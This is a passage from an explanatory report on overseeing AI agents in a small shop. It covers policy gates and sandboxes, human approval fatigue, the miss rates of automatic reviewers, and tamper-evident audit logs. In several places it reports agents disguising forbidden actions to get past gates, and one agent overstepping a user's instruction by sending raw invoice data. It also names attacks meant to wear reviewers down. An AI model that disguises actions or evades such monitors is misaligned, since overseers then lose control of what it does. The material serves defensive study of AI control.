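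The proposal by Rosomakho and colleagues settles part of this. The signed description can pass through several agents, but none may alter it, and it can identify the agent that attempted the refund. The authorisation server, not the agents, then selects the approver according to the organisation's policy. Somebody at the shop still has to write that policy and decide whether the manager or the accountant has the final say on refunds that cross from one team to another.

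Withdrawing permission is just as difficult. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, quotes a practitioner who suggests revoking a parent agent's access while a child agent has a tool call waiting, then checking that nothing unauthorised happens. The finance agent will fail this test if it checks only that the amount and card match the grant, because both still match. It must also check that the grant is still valid. Kasselman and co-authors set a general rule that systems must not keep using stored permissions after a revocation.

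### Dividing the work, and what it costs

Segregation of duties is harder to achieve between agents than between people. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can by routing them through one another. Having one agent request an action and another approve it therefore doesn't separate the duties if either can influence the other, for instance through the text they exchange.

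Jing's design has four roles. The agent is the planner and drafts actions. A policy gate applies fixed rules to allow each action, deny it or send it to a person. An executor rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. The gate contains no language model, so persuasive wording does not affect it, and its decision about an action is the same whichever model proposed it.

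The agent can submit an action as a typed command or as a structured form with fixed fields for the operation and its target. Forms are easier to check because the same action can be typed in many ways. A rule that blocks commands to delete a named file may miss one that uses an abbreviated name or an indirect path.

Jing tested successive versions of the system on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 workable attempts to disguise a forbidden action:

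| Set-up | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is an operating-system restriction on where a program can write or delete files. It accounts for the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, so a business that copied the four roles without the sandbox would get much less protection than the headline suggests.

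The sandbox also caused all the wrongful stops. Six of the 54 ordinary tasks failed, mostly because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox had closed. Aligning the two sets of rules better should reduce these failures. With only 54 tasks, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%.

The figures in the last row come partly from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 66 of those tests were usable. Five of the 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect. That is close to the simulated rate, but the simulation had predicted that different attacks would succeed. One of the five deleted a file on another drive without warning, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the drive where the agent worked.

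The tests covered only attacks on files and system settings on one Windows computer, so a shop can't expect the same 7.7% for refunds and emails. The faults Jing found in the approvals carry over better, because a payment can change after approval just as a file can. Jing found none of the four faults by reviewing the design. The reusable approval, for example, looked like a passed test until Jing tried to use it twice.

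The tests also had no human approver. As with the instruction-only models, Jing counted every action that the gate would have sent to a person as permitted, which makes the results look worse than they would with a careful manager. But Jing warns that an agent in interactive use can ask a person for wider access than the sandbox allows, and that people can be persuaded to grant it.

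## Whether the person approving really decides

An approval gate can hold a refund until the right manager has signed in and seen the exact amount, but it can't make the manager think about whether to approve it. When researchers have measured how often people stop a bad action that an agent asks them to approve, the rates have mostly been low. At least two makers of coding agents now have software do most of the reviewing by default.

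### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

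The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automatic reviewer that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Only six of the commands it allowed were blocked by testers. Those figures imply that neither blocked the remaining 110 commands, and that adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

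People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, or the people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in that later group.

Chance can't explain a figure as low as 13.6% with this many testers. The setting is a bigger worry, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. That may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. The study covered only coding and used the kind of commands that auto mode is meant to catch. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product and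 published the result to justify a launch.

People do much better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a scalex.dev blog post, reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two in three of them. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command and struggle mainly to stay alert when such commands are very rare. Players still approved one familiar-looking command 64.7% of the time, although the history above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server.

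The kitchenware shop's manager is in a different position from either group. She knows the suppliers, is responsible for the money, and may see six requests a day. The 13.6% figure shows how low a catch rate can fall, but it is not an estimate of hers.

If her rate were that low, she would stop an average of 0.68 of the five dangerous requests in a batch of 1,000, and there would be a 48% chance that she stopped none. The average would fall to 0.25 at the late-session rate of 5% and rise to 4.45 at auto mode's rate of 89%.

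### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts and infers that many of them click by reflex. The rate doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer could approve even more. If 5 of 1,000 requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 995, a rate of 99.5%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would match the users' 97% but stop only 0.15 dangerous requests on average. The important measure is the share of dangerous requests a person rejects, and calculating it requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

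Users do push back elsewhere, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a developer may reject a plan as a matter of taste and loses little by doing so before the work starts. Still, the rate shows that users are able to refuse approval.

Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

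Repeated approval is a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. A tool that treated forty quick approvals as a standing preference could make a lasting rule out of decisions someone made in a single afternoon while tired or rushed.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A manager with this bias reads a refund request and believes it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alerts multiply, and it can lead a manager to stop reading the requests.

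Medicine has the better experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had six written cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the answers, and the doctors with the flawed advice scored 14 points lower after adjustment. The gap was probably larger in the three flawed cases, because the average includes three cases with sound advice. Consulting the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors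 did.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

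In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no measurable difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

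The study was observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Dismissing a reminder is also often the right decision. But the pattern suggests that repeated requests for the same approval are a bigger problem than a manager's workload.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving agents' actions one by one is already under strain. It cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

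### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the software that did much better than the testers. Its core is a classifier, a language model that sorts proposed actions into "allow" and "block". The classifier doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. Leaving these out also removes useful context. If the shop used such a reviewer and its agent tried to refund order 4471, the classifier couldn't check whether the order number came from the customer's email or the agent made it up.

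Review has two stages. A fast filter flags actions, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about only the flagged ones. In a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent is told why and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

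Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, instead lets its reviewer open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command that runs a script is only as safe as the script. Opening files gives the reviewer some of the missing context but also exposes it to anything an attacker has written in them. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of harmful actions it misses, so their figures show that the tool is convenient but not whether it is safe.

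Both Anthropic and outside researchers have published miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, run in April. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not, then judged the 253 changes the agent tried to make. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and used the results to improve the classifier.

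| Test of auto mode, 2026 | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, March: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, March: 10,000 ordinary tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: deliberately ambiguous requests | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those the classifier reviewed | 31.9% of those it reviewed |
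| Anthropic, August: 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Apollo Research, August: synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | – |

Each test used different material, so these rows don't form a trend. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

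The spread shows where the classifier is weak. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Office instructions are often just as vague. "Sort out the Henderson order" could mean a refund, a replacement or a phone call, so the shop's situation is closer to the test by Ji and colleagues than to the test with clearly dangerous commands.

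### Software or a named person

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release extended this to every plan. The argument for this default is that the alternative, in practice, is a person who barely looks at the prompts or has switched them off. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The developer Simon Willison points out that even on the experiment's figures, 11% of the dangerous commands would have gone through.

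Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, instead blame people's poor performance on the way companies build and deploy agents, which leaves a tired user to check too much material with little help. They argue that more automation makes this worse because people lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on users' approvals, because careless approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

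Mitchell and colleagues' evidence that AI use erodes skill comes partly from self-reports and from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, and they call some of it early. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, but an agent asks the person to approve a step in a plan that is already running.

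A common compromise is for software to clear the routine actions and send the doubtful ones to a person. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. In another group, a model screened the actions first and correctly referred all seven to the person, who still approved 46.1% of them. Those participants were no more careful, even though they saw only ten prompts instead of 18. Some of the seven were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and a participant may have wanted it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will scrutinise whatever the software sends them.

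Much of the dispute is about which person the software is compared with. Anthropic compares it with the average user clicking through prompts, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Mitchell and colleagues have in mind a reviewer with time, training and good information, but few studies have measured such reviewers. Error rates also can't settle the question of responsibility. A business can hold a manager, but not a classifier, accountable for a bad approval, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of their error rates.

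For the shop, the evidence favours using both the classifier and the manager, on different actions. People are least reliable in long runs of routine prompts, so the classifier suits frequent actions that the shop can reverse. The classifier is least reliable when an instruction is ambiguous, and the manager has the advantage there because she knows what she meant. The few irreversible actions should go to her, and the classifier should be able to block them but never approve them.

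### Making the person's decision count

Asking for approval less often can let more overreach through, as Yan's experiment shows, although it is the usual first remedy and Turan's model of a tiring reviewer supports it. A third group in the experiment set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who ruled on every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the rules sent back to them. Fewer prompts probably help only if each one presents a decision worth making, such as whether to approve a whole plan or a batch of refunds with every amount listed. The 39% rejection rate for plans is suggestive, but it isn't a test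 of this idea.

There is better evidence for clearer explanations. Tencent's CodeBuddy translates complicated commands into plain language, such as telling the user that a database backup won't alter the original. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

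Eighty volunteers each ruled on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

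On the last screen, the auditor request came with a sentence explaining that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. A monitor that tracks where files come from supplied this sentence, not the agent. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from stating the consequence might be chance, since the plausible range runs from 20 points better than the log to four points worse. Neither screen did well when the problem ran through several files. The last screen took twice as long as the short description, but at the £2 for four minutes assumed earlier, the extra 17 seconds would cost the shop about 14p.

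A second opinion may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice, with deliberate errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy record and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice, though the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. IMDA suggests that approval requests include a confidence score. Models often overestimate their own accuracy, so the score should come from something other than the agent.

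IMDA also suggests requiring a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action, but gives no test results. Writing a reason slows the reviewer down and gives an auditor something to read, but this stops working once she starts pasting in the same sentence every time. Mitchell and colleagues propose a variant that is harder to fake, in which the reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's. The shop's manager would read the complaint and write down the refund she thinks is due before seeing the agent's figure.

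A business can test whether any of this works by planting requests with known errors, as Anthropic did in its study. The shop could submit a refund to a card that doesn't match the order, and have the payment service refuse it even if the manager approves. The test should record whether she rejects the refund, not just whether she notices the mismatch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos spotted 44% of the planted errors but seldom revised their own ratings in response.

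Planted requests can measure the catch rate (q in the earlier formula), which approval counts can't. It takes time to plant enough of them for a precise estimate, because a manager who catches ten out of twenty could have a true rate anywhere between 30% and 70%. These studies used planted errors to measure attention and don't show that planting errors improves it.

Override rates and response times are easier to collect. IMDA recommends tracking both, because few rejections or very fast answers may signal rubber-stamping. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose pattern differs sharply from their colleagues'. Mitchell and colleagues would also check whether review time rises when requests become more complex. But a good agent also produces few rejections, and an expert answers quickly, so an unusual result is a reason to plant a test, not proof of neglect.

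Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. People adjust their behaviour to whatever their employer measures, and a manager appraised on response times can leave each request open while she does something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also think nobody should approve a request they gain from, which at the shop rules out a customer service manager whose bonus depends on how quickly complaints are closed.

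## How an append-only log shows tampering

The kitchenware shop may later have to show what the manager approved. If the approval is stored in an ordinary database, anyone with the administrator's password can change it without leaving a trace. An append-only log is meant to prevent such changes, but software can't stop someone who controls the machine from altering the files stored on it. Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting log entries, and that cryptography can only ensure that somebody else is able to notice.

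### A chain of three entries

Tamper-evident logs depend on a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the input gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an input they can't guess, so the hash serves as a fingerprint of the input. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret key, so an auditor can check a record against its hash, but a forger can also compute a new hash for an altered record.

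A hash chain includes the previous entry's fingerprint in each new one:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

H is the hash function, entry(i) is the content of entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the cookery school's refund went wrong. The manager approved only £400, but a faulty gate let the full £4,000 through. The log has three entries, shown here with invented hashes of four characters:

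| i | entry(i) | h(i−1) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a refund of £4,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves a refund of £400 | 7c1e | b20f |
| 3 | Payment service refunds £4,000 | b20f | 49d3 |

An employee who wants to hide the fault changes £400 to £4,000 in entry 2. An auditor then recomputes every hash. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives e85a where the log has b20f, so the check fails at entry 2.

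A more careful employee would also replace b20f with e85a. Entry 2 then passes, but entry 3 fails, because hashing it together with e85a gives 1f67 and the log has 49d3. If the employee replaces that hash too, every check passes. A program can do the same to a long log. *AuditWeave* (2026), a tool for recording AI-assisted work, wrote about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, someone could rebuild a million entries in about 22 seconds.

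The employee gets caught only if somebody else has a copy of 49d3. Suppose the shop had emailed that hash to its outside accountant on the evening of the refund. The altered log gives 1f67 for entry 3, which doesn't match the accountant's copy, and the employee can't change that copy. The copy is a checkpoint, a short value that identifies the contents of the whole log at one moment and is held by someone other than the log's keeper. It covers all three entries because each hash depends on the one before.

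A checkpoint doesn't cover anything written after it. The keeper can still rewrite those entries, or delete them and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain chain exposed the change at every position except the last entry, which no later entry refers to.

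Even that result depends on the attacker leaving the later hashes unchanged. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created a second history with correct hashes throughout, the chain exposed none of the ten forgeries, but comparing the log with fingerprints published outside it exposed all ten.

Hashes can also raise false alarms. If one program writes an amount as 400 and another writes it as 400.0, the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use a strict format in which the same data always produces the same bytes.

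### From hash chains to Merkle trees

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the log of a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted computer elsewhere. For each entry, the machine uses its current key to compute a code, then hashes the key to get the next one and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over finds only the current key and can't work back to earlier ones, so he can't forge codes for old entries. The trusted computer can recompute all the keys and detect changed or missing entries.

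Entries written after the takeover are unprotected, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. The method also fails if the log's keeper is dishonest from the start and has kept the first key, which is a risk for a shop whose vendor keeps the log.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that nobody can trust the log's keeper, so outside auditors hold the keeper's signed checkpoints and demand proofs. With a hash chain, these proofs are unwieldy because an auditor checking one old entry must work through everything between it and the checkpoint. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach put the size of such a proof at about 800 MB, compared with 3 KB in their own design.

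It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log of four entries:

- A, B, C and D are the hashes of entries 1 to 4.
- AB = H(A, B) and CD = H(C, D).
- The root is H(AB, CD), and it serves as the checkpoint.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor the entry plus D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log in that form. This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor never sees the other three entries, which may concern other customers. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so proving one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

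A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is H(ABCD, EFGH), where ABCD is the old root and EFGH is the hash covering the four new entries. The auditor already has ABCD, so the keeper supplies EFGH. Hashing the two together gives the new root only if the first four entries are the same as before. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes. Without this proof, the keeper could issue checkpoints on Monday and Friday that match two different histories.

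These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. As Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing". Auditors must also compare checkpoints with one another, because a dishonest log keeper could show the shop's accountant one history and its bank another.

The best-known use of this idea is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. It uses the trees that Crosby and Wallach described, as Nordberg (2014) noted in *Auditable logs?*, a mailing-list post. Website owners have a reason to read those logs, since an unfamiliar certificate may mean someone is impersonating their site. No one has a similar reason to read an agent's log, so the shop would have to appoint a reader.

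### Whom each protection stops

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Signatures, hash chains and the other protections work against different people:

| Protection | Whom it stops or exposes | Who can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Stop the agent, and staff who have no permission to edit | An administrator, or a thief with the administrator's password |
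| Write-once storage | Stops everyone, including administrators, from changing stored entries | Anyone who can destroy or replace the storage |
| Hash chain | Exposes anyone who edits an entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Anyone who can rewrite the rest of the log |
| Signatures | Expose anyone who alters or forges an entry without the private key | The holder of the key, often the log's keeper |
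| Outside checkpoint | Exposes the keeper as well, for entries up to the checkpoint | A keeper who colludes with the checkpoint's holder |

Write-once storage can be very simple. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a recordable disc or a paper printout, and mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. None of the five protections helps if the harness wrote a false entry or left one out.

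Nian and colleagues rank logs on four levels of integrity. At Level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At Level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and Level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can check. Only two of the agent-auditing approaches they compared had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

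Asking a vendor which level it meets is a useful first question, but the scale ranks techniques without considering who might tamper with the log. A Level 1 log on write-once storage may resist a dishonest administrator better than a Level 2 chain in an ordinary database. The scale also has no level for outside checkpoints. A vendor that holds the only signing key can truthfully report Level 3 and still be able to rewrite the log and sign it again. So the shop should also ask who holds the key and who receives the checkpoints.

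If the vendor keeps the log, the shop is the outsider and can hold the checkpoints itself. The vendor should sign each checkpoint so that it can't claim in a dispute that the shop made it up.

PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions on a person's own computer, shows why it matters who keeps the checkpoint. In a test reported in *Right to History*, its developer, Zhang (2026), bypassed the program and edited the third of five entries directly in the database. The altered entry failed an inclusion check because the original root was still available for comparison. However, Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the entries and rebuild the tree. The log can therefore protect the computer's owner from her agent, but it can't convince anyone else that she hasn't rewritten it herself.

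### What the protection costs

The cryptography takes very little time. Adding an entry to a hash chain took 0.73 microseconds (millionths of a second) in *Governed MCP* (2026) and under 15 in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026). Signatures took longer, about 102 microseconds in *Authenticated Workflows* and 23 in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), which used a different type of signature. Saving an entry to disk so that it survives a restart takes about a millisecond, according to *Governed MCP*, which omits that step because of the delay.

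Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much time and storage each layer adds to a log. They simulated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls and repeated the test 30 times. A plain log took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes per event. Adding a structured format, a hash chain, a Merkle tree and signed checkpoints raised this to about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so 100,000 events would fill about 51 MB. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event also closed a batch and signed a checkpoint. The added time was even smaller when they replayed five real sessions of a coding agent, though these contained only 38 events.

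PunkGo is slower because it saves every action to a database. Over 200 runs of each type of action on a desktop computer, it took a median of 0.7 milliseconds to record a read and about 1.3 to record a change. It handled roughly 400 actions a second, far more than the shop needs. Its weak point is producing proofs. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries is only 448 bytes, but took 19 milliseconds to generate because the program loads the whole tree each time. Zhang tried a log of 100,000 entries and found the test impractical. Merkle trees don't require loading every hash, so changing the program to load only the hashes it needs would fix this.

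Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, their own approval gate with a signed and chained log, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in a test of 1,000 consecutive tool calls. That figure includes reading the arguments, a network round trip, classifying the call and checking it against policy, as well as logging. The checks that Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 0.17 milliseconds per request, but their simulation ran in a single process with no network.

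All these researchers timed their own systems, often on artificial workloads, so the real delays may be longer. But the shop's agent may wait one to 30 seconds for the model to respond, so a delay several times longer than even the 8.3 milliseconds could go unnoticed. The larger burden is the time people spend looking after the keys, receiving the checkpoints and checking the log against them.

### An auditor or a blockchain

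A blockchain is a database that many independent computers copy and extend, so that no single operator can quietly rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain to publish a 32-byte fingerprint of each batch of events, along with a pointer to the previous fingerprint. They estimate that this would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The estimates combine measured computing work with assumed fees.

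They report that only the version with a blockchain let a neutral outsider verify the log, but it was the only version they tested with an outside checkpoint. An accountant who held the same fingerprints could have exposed the same forgeries. They largely concede this when comparing the options. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for audits within one company. Two companies that have already agreed on an auditor may find a shared log or a time-stamping service cheaper and simpler.

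Even companies that distrust each other can use an older method, proposed by Schneier and Kelsey, in which machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and record them in each other's logs. If the shop and its supplier did this with signed hashes, neither could rewrite its history without contradicting a record the other holds.

A blockchain helps when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Suppose the shop's agent places a single order with an unfamiliar company's agent, and the two companies later disagree about what the shop authorised. No auditor holds checkpoints for both companies, but either one can look up a fingerprint on a public blockchain. The fingerprint also remains available if the shop's accountant retires or goes out of business.

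The blockchain stores only the log's fingerprint. If the shop loses its entries, the fingerprint proves just that some log existed. The other company must also know which blockchain account belongs to the shop, and somebody has to watch for missing fingerprints, because a dishonest keeper can delay publishing them. For most of what the shop's agent does, a nightly email to the accountant is enough. Each day's entries can still be rewritten until that email is sent, so the shop could send an extra checkpoint after every refund above £200.

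### Erasing a customer from the log

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can often require a business to erase their personal data. The shop's log contains customers' names, complaints and card details. If the shop deletes an entry from a simple hash chain, the next check fails just as it would after tampering.

The usual way to allow erasure is to encrypt each entry's content and compute the hash chain from the encrypted text. To erase an entry, the shop destroys its key. The encrypted text stays the same, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read the content. Zhang proposes this for PunkGo, with a separate key for each person, but has not built it.

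In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software derives each event's key from a batch key, which comes from a master secret. Destroying an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive the event's key again. The same is true of destroying the batch key while the master secret exists. Giving each customer an independent random key avoids this problem.

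The same design keeps a hash of the readable content. Somebody who suspects that an erased entry recorded a £45 refund to a particular customer may be able to check by hashing that guess and comparing it with the stored hash. Computing the hash from the encrypted text, as Zhang plans to, prevents this check once the key is gone.

Data protection authorities accept this method only in part. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed it in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (July 2026). The EDPB agrees that destroying the key makes encrypted data unintelligible, but only if the key never leaked, and only until someone breaks the encryption. It says encrypted personal data is still personal data, and advises against putting such data on a blockchain even in encrypted or hashed form. It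 also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, very little changed from the 2025 draft, so businesses have had time to anticipate this position.

The guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to a chain that a single organisation runs for itself. The EDPB says its measures could still be useful for such a chain. The guidelines don't bind the British regulator, so a shop in the UK would need to check that regulator's position.

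The EDPB prefers to keep the personal data outside the chain and store only a proof that it existed, such as a keyed hash, which nobody can test guesses against without a secret key. The shop can easily keep the complaint and the customer's name in an ordinary database and put only the keyed hash in the log. When the customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the database record and the key. Unlike the users of a public blockchain, it can also delete any encrypted copies, because it knows where they all are. It must also consider the order number and other details left readable in the log, because they still identify the customer if another system links them to her name.

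Erasing an entry also destroys the evidence of what the agent did for that customer, although what remains still helps to verify the neighbouring entries. The shop therefore needs to know whether another law requires it to keep the record before it deletes anything. When entries have only reached the end of their retention period, Crosby and Wallach's tree can keep the hash of each deleted entry in its place, and the keeper can prove that it removed only what an agreed rule allowed.

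## Whether the log records everything the agent did

A hash chain with outside checkpoints can show that nobody has changed the kitchenware shop's log since the harness wrote it, but not that the entries were true or that the harness logged every action. Zhao points out that auditors test these two properties separately, as "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) and "completeness" (the record covers every event). Completeness is harder to test because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. If the harness never logged a refund, the chain would show no gap, because it links only the entries that the harness writes.

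### How actions go missing

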